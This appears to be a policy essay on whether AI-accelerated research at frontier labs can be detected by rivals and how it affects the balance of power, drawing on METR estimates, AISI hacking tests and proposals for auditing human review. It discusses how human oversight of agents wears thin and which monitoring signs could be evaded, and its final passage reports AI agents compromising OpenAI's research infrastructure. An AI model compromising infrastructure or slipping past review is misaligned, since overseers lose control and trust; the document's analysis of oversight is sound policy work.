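Productivity can rise more than the pace of progress because some parts of research don't speed up. Suppose a project takes five weeks of staff work and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff work four times as fast, the project takes six and a quarter weeks instead of ten, so its pace rises by a factor of 1.6. Even if the staff work took no time, the pace would only double.

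Researchers who work faster can also run more experiments at once, but only if the company has the chips. And if they try their best ideas first, the extra experiments will tend to be less valuable. If progress rises with the square root of research labour, doubling progress takes four times the labour. If it rises with the cube root, as in the earlier example of a tenfold speedup, doubling takes eight times the labour. *Autonomy Threat Models* reports Anthropic's view that a fourfold gain is well short of what doubling progress would require, which implies that the company expects returns to diminish faster than a square-root relationship would predict.

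Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale. With Mythos Preview included, the index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the faster rise to particular advances by human researchers. It also investigated early claims that AI had made large research discoveries on its own, and found that they did not hold up.

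Another reason Anthropic gave for not treating this jump as a sign of automation is that the index is backward-looking. A new model's score reflects the work that went into building it, including any work by earlier models, but not what the new model will contribute to its successor. This seriously limits the index's value to a government hoping for early warning, because whatever Mythos Preview contributed to Anthropic's research after February could affect the index only once the company had trained and tested another model.

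### The latest determinations

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of July 15. A news item on the brokerage Webull's site summarised the report's findings on research. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's main codebases, and AI had made research significantly faster. Anthropic didn't yet believe research was going twice as fast as it would have without AI, but it was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

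Anthropic was even less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to this version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public version gave readers the impression that Anthropic was below its threshold.

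On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models might plausibly have crossed the company's "early warning threshold". That was 113 days after the date the risk report covered. If progress was twice as fast as usual, those 113 days brought more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress.

In the meantime, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and determined that it did not cross the threshold. Anthropic said it had not observed "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. METR does agree with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A threshold that a company crosses while the danger is still low can give useful warning even if the company recognises the crossing a few months late.

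METR also investigated the pace of Anthropic's research directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on its index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

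*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's explanation in April that human advances had caused the earlier jump.

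Whether these figures meet Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads it. Under the policy, the total pace must have doubled, and automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of that. If the total speedup is 1.9, Anthropic is roughly at the threshold on this reading. The September wording, "AI-attributable 2×", could instead mean that AI must account for the whole doubling. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which is still some way below 2. METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also differ from the one Anthropic would use.

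In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The essay also notes that Anthropic had just told prospective investors, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless decided that month that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, based on METR's figures.

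Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot judge for themselves whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of AI R&D. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. If people with this much access need months to decide whether a company has doubled its pace, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better.

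Cotra calculates that if each acceleration leads to the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A delay of 113 days would then take up almost a third of the time left. If the acceleration levels off instead, the same delay will matter much less.

OpenAI has made no comparable finding about its own research. In its September 3 safety overview for Astra, it rated the model Critical for hacking but gave no rating for self-improvement. Three days later, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch, the company announced that it had reached its long-standing goal of an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gives only a 43 percent chance that this system meets the original goal, because it is unclear how autonomous the system is. Even a system that met the goal would be far less capable than the superhuman scientist described in OpenAI's leading indicator.

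FutureSearch cites the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which lists both critical levels for machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a 31 percent chance that Google will report crossing one of its research thresholds by the end of 2027.

| Company | Ability that crosses the threshold | Pace that crosses the threshold | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | No self-improvement rating in Astra's safety overview (September 2026) |
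| Anthropic | Replacing all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the baseline, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | Not crossed (November 2026), disputed by Cotra and Mowshowitz |
| Google DeepMind | A critical level for automation | A critical level for acceleration | Neither reached (Gemini 4 Argon) |

### How well AI systems do research

A model can pass every research task in a test and still be a poor researcher. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview and found that it was significantly more useful for research than earlier models but showed poor judgment, tested hypotheses badly and drew overconfident conclusions.

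The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 fits the same pattern. METR judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on one research task and on what Anthropic reported in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Evaluators can score tasks that have checkable answers, but they have to rely on opinion to judge whether a model chose a worthwhile question or drew a sensible conclusion. Tests are therefore most precise for the work that models already do well. If judgment is the last ability a model needs before it can replace a research team, test scores may give little sign that the model has gained it.

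Judging by METR's evidence, Anthropic probably has not crossed the ability half of its threshold, but METR estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. A rival that waited for a model able to replace every researcher would have had no warning from Anthropic in 2026, even though the gap between them may have been widening at twice the usual rate.

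## Whether a fixed model can change the balance of power

The second premise behind the claim that capability thresholds come too late is that a faster research process shifts power more than the models it produces. A rival that overlooked the faster research at Anthropic missed something important only if this premise is true. It holds up fairly well as a claim about which advantages last. It is wrong if it means that no finished model could upset the balance of power, because a few months' advantage may be enough for a state that can use it quickly.

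### How a lead grows or shrinks

The earlier formula for a project's lead, *L* + (*s* − 1)*t*, gives a rough comparison, though it is only an illustration and assumes that the rival keeps to the ordinary pace of progress. With a starting lead of six months, the results are:

| Time since the start | Project stops at a fixed model | Research at twice the ordinary pace | Research at ten times the ordinary pace |
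|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 6 months | None | 12 months | 5 years |
| 12 months | Rival is 6 months ahead | 18 months | 9 years 6 months |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the tenfold pace as an illustration. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is much closer to the middle column.

The harm from noticing late also depends on the project's pace. Suppose a rival learns of the project after 42 days, the time between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. At ten times the ordinary pace, the lead has grown by 378 days. At twice the pace, it has grown by 42 days. If the project stopped at a fixed model, the lead has shrunk by 42 days. But the change in the lead is an incomplete measure of the harm if the model was able to do something terrible in its first week.

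### What the formula leaves out

The rival may speed up too. After six months at the ordinary pace, it reaches the point where the leader's research sped up, and it may then automate its own research. If both now work ten times as fast as before, the leader is still six months ahead by the calendar, but those six months contain five years of ordinary progress. An analyst who kept correctly reporting a six-month gap would miss that the gap in ability had grown tenfold.

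Returns may also diminish. If research runs at ten times its usual speed for three months and then falls back to normal, the lead stops growing at two years and nine months. If progress stops altogether, the lead starts to shrink, and the project is in the same position as one that chose to stop at a fixed model. A chip shortage would have a milder effect, reducing the speedup without ending it.

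Theft eliminates a fixed lead more completely than a growing one. A rival that steals a fixed model has caught up, at least in the quality of its models. If it steals month-old weights from a project moving at ten times the ordinary pace, it is already ten months of ordinary progress behind when it starts using them, and it will fall further behind unless it can run its own research as fast.

The biggest omission is how technical progress leads to power, because nobody knows how many years of AI progress it takes to gain a given military advantage. Two years might be enough to produce a decisive weapon, or ten might mostly improve civilian products such as office software.

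### A fixed model can keep working

A model's output can grow after its weights stop changing, because its owner can run more copies, give each copy more time to work, and set them new tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state's power will depend on both the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips that can run them. On that view, a state that doubled its stock of chips would become more powerful without training a new model.

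Tests of hacking ability support the point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos Preview attack simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model kept getting further as the testers let it process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expected it to improve beyond that limit. What a fixed model can do therefore depends partly on how much computing power is used to run it, and a government with plenty of chips might get more out of the same weights than any tester had.

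Rivals would probably fear a model's use in weapons research most. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", which would be true of a superintelligent model even if no one was still improving it. Suppose a fixed model makes weapons research twelve times as fast, and a rival needs six months to build or steal an equal model. In those six months, the leader does six years' worth of weapons research and the rival does half a year's worth. When the rival gets its model, the leader is five and a half years' worth of research ahead, and it keeps that lead as long as both sides work at the same speed.

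This is the same calculation as for a recursion, applied to weapons instead of AI. It suggests that the premise is partly wrong. A continuing process does widen the gap between states, but that process could be weapons research by a model that never changes.

The factor of twelve is made up for this example, and it would be hard to reach in any field that needs physical tests. An AI system might propose a thousand designs for a missile interceptor in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build one and test it. Work done entirely on computers, such as looking for flaws in software, has fewer of these delays.

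A fixed model could also do AI research, which would start the recursion that the premise contrasts with a fixed model. A state that has a model capable of automating AI research, and enough chips to run it, can start that process whenever it likes, so its rivals might reasonably fear the model before it has done any research. METR doubts that any of the Anthropic models it has assessed could fully automate AI research, so this worry is still about future models.

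### Hacking as the test case

A fixed model might also need only one ability to be decisive. Hacking is the most likely candidate, because a cyberattack needs no factory and can take effect within hours. Hacking is also the ability with the best evidence from 2026.

AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network was weakly defended and had no security staff, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

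Even this model changed while its name stayed the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI's test of a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model's weights), which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed to beat a simulated industrial control system, but the newer one did so in three of ten attempts. A rival who relied on the first results would have underestimated the newer version.

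OpenAI's Astra went further in expert-led tests that OpenAI described in September. It found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general instruction.

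AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes its hardest test so far, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 for one of these attacks. At that price, ten thousand attempts would cost less than $1.7 million, so the owner of a fixed model could mount attacks on a scale that no team of human hackers could match. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about eleven weeks earlier, typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. Further development had cut the cost by about 60 percent, which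 put anyone still using the older model at a disadvantage.

The conditions of the test limit what it shows about war. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and that no security team was monitoring the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

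AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. They do not show whether the models could get in from outside, avoid detection or do lasting damage. In a separate test on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

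None of this comes close to a strategic monopoly, in which a state's nuclear weapons no longer protect it. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably harden their nuclear systems against cyberattack well enough to still be able to retaliate. A disarming attack would also have to work almost everywhere at once. If an arsenal depended on 50 independent systems, and an attack on each had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of disabling all 50 would be about half of one percent. If each attack had a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of disabling all 50 would still be only about 60 percent.

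Twelve successes in twelve runs can't establish that kind of reliability. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in all twelve. The danger would be much greater if the 50 systems shared a flaw, because a model that found it once might be able to break into all of them.

Subnuclear dominance is easier to imagine, because an attacker can cripple a country without disabling every power station. A fixed model somewhat better than Astra might be enough, provided it could get past people actively defending their networks.

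### How governments reacted

Governments took these models seriously, which matters because whether a project counts as destabilizing depends partly on what rivals believe. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically increasing cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was meanwhile debating how to release Mythos 5 and Fable 5 safely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results the day they came out. Its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), said that progress in frontier AI changed "the risk calculus for all organisations".

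In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese officials feared the United States could turn Anthropic's Mythos model into an offensive cyber weapon. Washington had cut off foreign access to the model in June, and the officials also resented that China could not use it even for ordinary work. They were drafting possible responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and trade restrictions on American AI companies. Such penalties would have had little effect on Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China.

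In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen listed six AI risks, starting with the threat to China's political and ideological security. Nonetheless, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP story in Gulf News, reports that the models' hacking ability was changing how Beijing saw the dangers of AI more generally.

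Other reactions in China favored self-reliance. A commentary on China-US Focus argued that the release of Mythos made independent technology a fundamental national interest for China. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cited a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to China's best models.

These reactions count against the strong version of the premise. Officials in Beijing treated Mythos, an American model, as a security threat before they had evidence of a recursion. But the responses reported so far are warnings, restrictions on access and plans for sanctions, which are much milder than sabotaging a datacentre. Beijing apparently did not see Mythos as a bid for dominance that it had to stop by force.

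Chen's article on hacking doesn't show that Chinese officials care more about hacking than about automated research. Officials may have reacted to what they could see. Anthropic and AISI had published detailed results on hacking by April, while METR's estimate of the pace of Anthropic's research came out after Chen's article. Chen had also written about the balance of power more broadly months before the hacking article. In April, MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported Chen's warning that military AI was becoming a key front in the rivalry between great powers.

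### How soon rivals catch up

Anthropic's lead over other American companies in AI hacking ability lasted less than a month. It announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a competitor can catch up by continuing to improve its own models, without learning how Anthropic built Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that AISI also concluded the gains were not confined to one family of models.

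But OpenAI had caught up with an older version of Mythos Preview. In the test of the newer checkpoint, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview but half as many as the newer one. A competitor can match a fixed model within weeks and still be behind the company that built it.

It also doesn't help Beijing if another American company matches the model. The most careful recent comparison that bears on China is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. It compares the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two leading open-weight models AISI tested in 2026, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, are both Chinese. AISI found that they trailed the closed models by four to seven months. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

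| Earlier model | Matched by | Measure | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-5.5 | AISI's hacking tests | Less than a month |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

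Chinese models seem to have trailed American ones in general ability by a similar margin in 2025. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put the gap at three to six months, close to Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of six.

The narrower gap in hacking is hard to reconcile with the formula. If METR is right, Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025. A rival improving at the ordinary pace can't gain on a leader that has sped up, so either Chinese developers also sped up or hacking tests are a poor measure of the overall lead.

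The comparison also omits the strongest American models. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview the month Opus 4.6 came out. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

Reports differ on how soon China would match Mythos. By June 30, twelve weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) described a Chinese model that rivalled it at finding vulnerabilities, which is only part of carrying out an attack. In July, ChinaTalk still described a full Chinese equivalent as a future event, citing a prediction by Z.ai cofounder Jie Tang that China would have one before the end of the year. If Tang is right, the lead will have lasted less than nine months.

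### Theft and copying

A rival may be able to steal a model instead of building its own. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely do this if it wanted to. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal AI models until recently. Lohn said the best models now gave a tactical advantage in hacking, and China couldn't try Mythos because Anthropic didn't offer it to the public. Keeping a model private may therefore lengthen its owner's lead but also make theft more attractive.

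Chinese developers can also learn from a model without taking its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based groups of doing this on an industrial scale through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a September advisory, three American security agencies dated the practice to at least late 2024. China rejected the accusation, according to the AP report *China Stealing American AI?* (2026), published by K-LOVE. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) described a grey market of relay services that let Chinese developers use American models not officially available in mainland China.

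Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so it is less of a threat to a model that roughly 50 organisations can use, and no threat to one that only its developer can use. Rivals may therefore take longer to catch up with secret models than with public ones. Distillation also copies a model that already exists, so if a project keeps improving, a rival that distils its models is always copying an earlier version.

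### Patches and slow adoption

A hacking advantage also shrinks as defenders repair the flaws it depends on. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes warning. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Anyone who uses Linux can install these fixes, so finding flaws with American models makes Chinese computers safer too in some cases.

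The protection is uneven. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to its own partners, and one of ChinaTalk's writers describes the cybersecurity of Chinese state-owned companies as notoriously poor, so those companies may not install the patches they need. An NCSC official also argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so the model's owner might find new flaws faster than a rival could fix the old ones.

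The increase in cyberattacks lagged behind the new abilities. In September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Martin reported that observers had not yet seen attacks rise as much as patching had. In late November, the NCSC reported a marked increase in attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold access, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These reports mostly describe criminal activity, and they would not show whether a government was saving its best attack for a war.

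Armies are likely to be slower than criminals to make use of a fixed model. Even with a new weapon design, an army still needs factories, trained crews and a doctrine for using it. Hendrycks and colleagues class the design of military drones as a well-defined problem, but they put adapting military organisations to use AI among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution. Recorded Future also listed spreading AI through the economy as one of China's main challenges.

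Slow adoption particularly reduces the advantage from a fixed model, because rivals are catching up while the army reorganises. Suppose either side needs three years to field a new weapon, and the rival obtains an equal model six months after the leader. The rival can then field its own version six months after the leader does. Having the weapon alone for those six months matters only if the leader can use it to achieve something lasting.

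### What is left of the premise

A fixed model gives its owner a limited time to act. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a Chinese developer would need roughly four to nine months to match an American model's hacking ability, and less if it stole the weights. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the owner can turn the ability into an advantage that rivals can't reverse.

A fixed model could change the balance of power within a six-month lead by enabling a cyberattack that took two weeks to prepare, if the attack did enough damage. No published result shows that a current model could do this to a defended country, but the ability is improving fast enough that a government would be unwise to ignore it. A missile-defence system that took five years to build would come too late, unless the fixed model had also sped up weapons research so much that the rival could not catch up.

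The premise is much stronger for advantages that take years to build. Under the formula, a project that starts with a six-month lead and runs its research ten times as fast as a rival at the ordinary pace has a five-year lead after six months. It could then build the missile-defence system before its rival caught up. At twice the ordinary pace, the project would need four and a half years to reach the same lead.

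METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that slower rate, and Chinese developers have also made progress. At the pace measured so far, the research process is a slower threat to the balance of power than the tenfold example suggests, and a model with one very dangerous ability could still upset that balance first.

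## Whether the research process is easier to define and detect

A rival that fears faster research more than any finished model has to recognise automated research when it begins. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as a distinct activity, and a company with no human researchers would indeed be easy to tell apart from an ordinary one. But a company may spend a long time with AI systems doing nearly all the work and people approving it. Whether this counts as fully autonomous research depends on how much scrutiny the approval involves, which is hard to judge even from inside the company.

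### When a person approves every step

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for a red line that would bar an AI from replicating or upgrading itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The statement doesn't specify how much approval or assistance is enough. An engineer who clicks "approve" on a change without reading it has arguably approved it, but probably hasn't assisted.

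*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* addressed this question in April 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The paper, written by authors at Chinese and Western institutions, said the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. Its recommendations imply that approval is meaningful only if people understand what they are approving and would notice work that was never submitted for approval. The paper says developers should fully understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, and shouldn't let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. It also says developers should be able to catch an agent that starts an unauthorised training run.

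The same paper defines automation without reference to approval. Under this definition, AI agents have automated most of a company's research and engineering if losing them would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Laying off half the staff would cut output by roughly half, so a company passes this threshold once agents make its staff more than twice as productive. If Anthropic's staff were right that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, losing it would have cut their output by three quarters, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold by spring 2026.

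Anthropic uses a much more demanding definition. In *When AI builds itself*, it reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that "we are not there yet". A rival could date the start of recursive self-improvement very differently depending on which of the two definitions it used.

A second, higher threshold in *Bare Minimum Mitigations* does limit human help. Agents cross it if they can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. They must also be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Having a thousand employees approve the agents' work without reading it would not affect whether the threshold is crossed, because the definition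 concerns what people contribute. But it also concerns what the agents *can* do, so it is still a capability threshold. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* presents both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

### How review wears thin

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person's approval of work is meaningless if they don't understand it. They report that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the model's course and approves the result. The person doesn't have to understand the result. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

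Review can become a formality without any change in the rules if agents do more work per researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked in its research organisation. At that ratio, a researcher who spent half of each day on review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. If the ratio rose to 30, the researcher would have one minute.

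OpenAI also gives evidence that its staff were still doing more than approving work. They set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues object that intervention rates don't show whether a researcher understood the code or just saw that something had failed and asked the agent to try again.

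Outsiders can't read the companies' internal code reviews, so Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects, whose records are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 percent. Where there was no detectable use of AI, people still formally reviewed about 80 percent of proposed changes, as they had before, but their comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate. Where contributors had used AI, comments fell to 36 percent of that rate. A rule that counted approvals would have missed most of this decline. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and these projects may not resemble the leading companies.

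The paper's remedy is to have independent auditors choose a piece of research and, at short notice, question the team responsible for about ninety minutes without letting them use AI to answer. Someone on the team would have to be able to explain each important part of the design. Nobody would have to explain the model's inner workings, since no one in the industry can. If the team failed, the company would pause any release that depended on the research until the team could show they understood it.

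Auditors would need to check only a sample of the work. If people didn't understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such case. If that share were 5 percent, the same chance would require 90 audits. A three-month pilot would take an estimated 1,000 hours of auditors' time, but no company has tried one.

Two governments could write such a test into an agreement more easily than the phrase "meaningful approval". But it addresses the fear of losing control better than the fear of falling behind, because staff might understand every experiment they ran and still be improving their models at twice the ordinary pace.

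### Measures that may also lag

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over research and whether people can still oversee it. These include tracking how computing power is divided between activities, how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems may do without permission. Chan and colleagues warn that these lists may not match practice, because human approval may be "perfunctory".

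They describe tests of research ability as leading indicators and many of their other measures as lagging, because those measures record automation that has already happened. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that model tests come too late and the research process gives earlier warning. Both views can be true of different events. A rise in the number of research agents comes after the models can do the work, but it might still come well before their owner gains a decisive advantage.

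These measures might also miss the most important moment. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do almost all research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace of research. Automating that activity could greatly speed up progress but barely change the measures. In OpenAI's figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is only partly reassuring, because a decision about what to train next might fit in a paragraph.

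A spy who stole Anthropic's staff productivity survey would still not know how close the company was to doubling its progress, because people who have the figures disagree about what they imply. Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. A company with a true fourfold gain would be close to doubling its progress by Redwood's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's.

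### What each observer could see

An insider could get most of the evidence from ordinary company records. An inspector would need access and records that hadn't been falsified, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work from incomplete evidence. The entries below for foreign intelligence services are informed guesses, because they don't publish what they can detect.

| Sign | Insider | Inspector | Foreign service | Different from ordinary commercial use of agents? |
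|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used by research agents | Visible in job records | Visible if the records are honest | Needs a spy or a leak | Yes in the records, hardly at all from outside |
| Human hours per experiment | Measurable with time-tracking | Needs samples and interviews | Almost invisible | Yes, but a fall may only mean better tools |
| Pace of internal model versions | Visible | Visible in saved models and training logs | Mostly guesswork from releases and leaks | Somewhat, though companies also update products often |
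| Staffing | Visible | Visible | Partly visible on job sites | Not reliably |
| Power use | Visible | Measurable with a meter | Rough estimates from heat and satellite images | Training may differ, but research agents look like customers' agents |

How a company divides its computing power is probably the best of these signs. Chan and colleagues would compare the power it uses to run models for its own staff with the power it uses to run them for customers. If the company were simply growing, both would rise. But weak sales could also shift the balance, and companies guard this information because it reveals their computing capacity to competitors.

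Human hours are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. If staff worked the same hours as before, each experiment took fewer human hours. However, OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown greatly since 2025. More chips would let people run more experiments even if AI had taken over none of the thinking.

A fall in staff numbers would be easier for outsiders to notice, since researchers list their jobs on LinkedIn. But it might come too late, as a company close to a recursion might still be hiring. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still be doing the tasks that slow down the rest.

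Counting model versions raises a different problem, because a version can be a new generation or a minor correction. An insider could compare the versions' abilities, but that requires capability tests. A foreign intelligence service that saw only the versions' names would learn little about the pace of research.

Power use is the easiest sign to measure from a distance. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, with sudden drops towards an idle level of 20 to 25 percent. The load from inference, or running a finished model, varies more randomly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a harder case, in which a single meter records one dominant training run along with many smaller ones. It compares this with a datacentre where inference has replaced the dominant run.

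Distinguishing training from inference would help enforce a limit on large training runs, but it wouldn't identify recursive self-improvement. Research agents write code and plan experiments by inference, just as customers' agents do. Their experiments may be small training runs that resemble the ordinary workload of any busy datacentre. Customer demand falls at night, so an unusually steady load might be a clue, but a company could also fill those hours with discounted jobs.

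### A false alarm

OpenAI's safety measures in the summer of 2026 show how accurate information could mislead a rival. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks as part of the same response. Yet OpenAI's chart shows reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models between July 20 and August 6.

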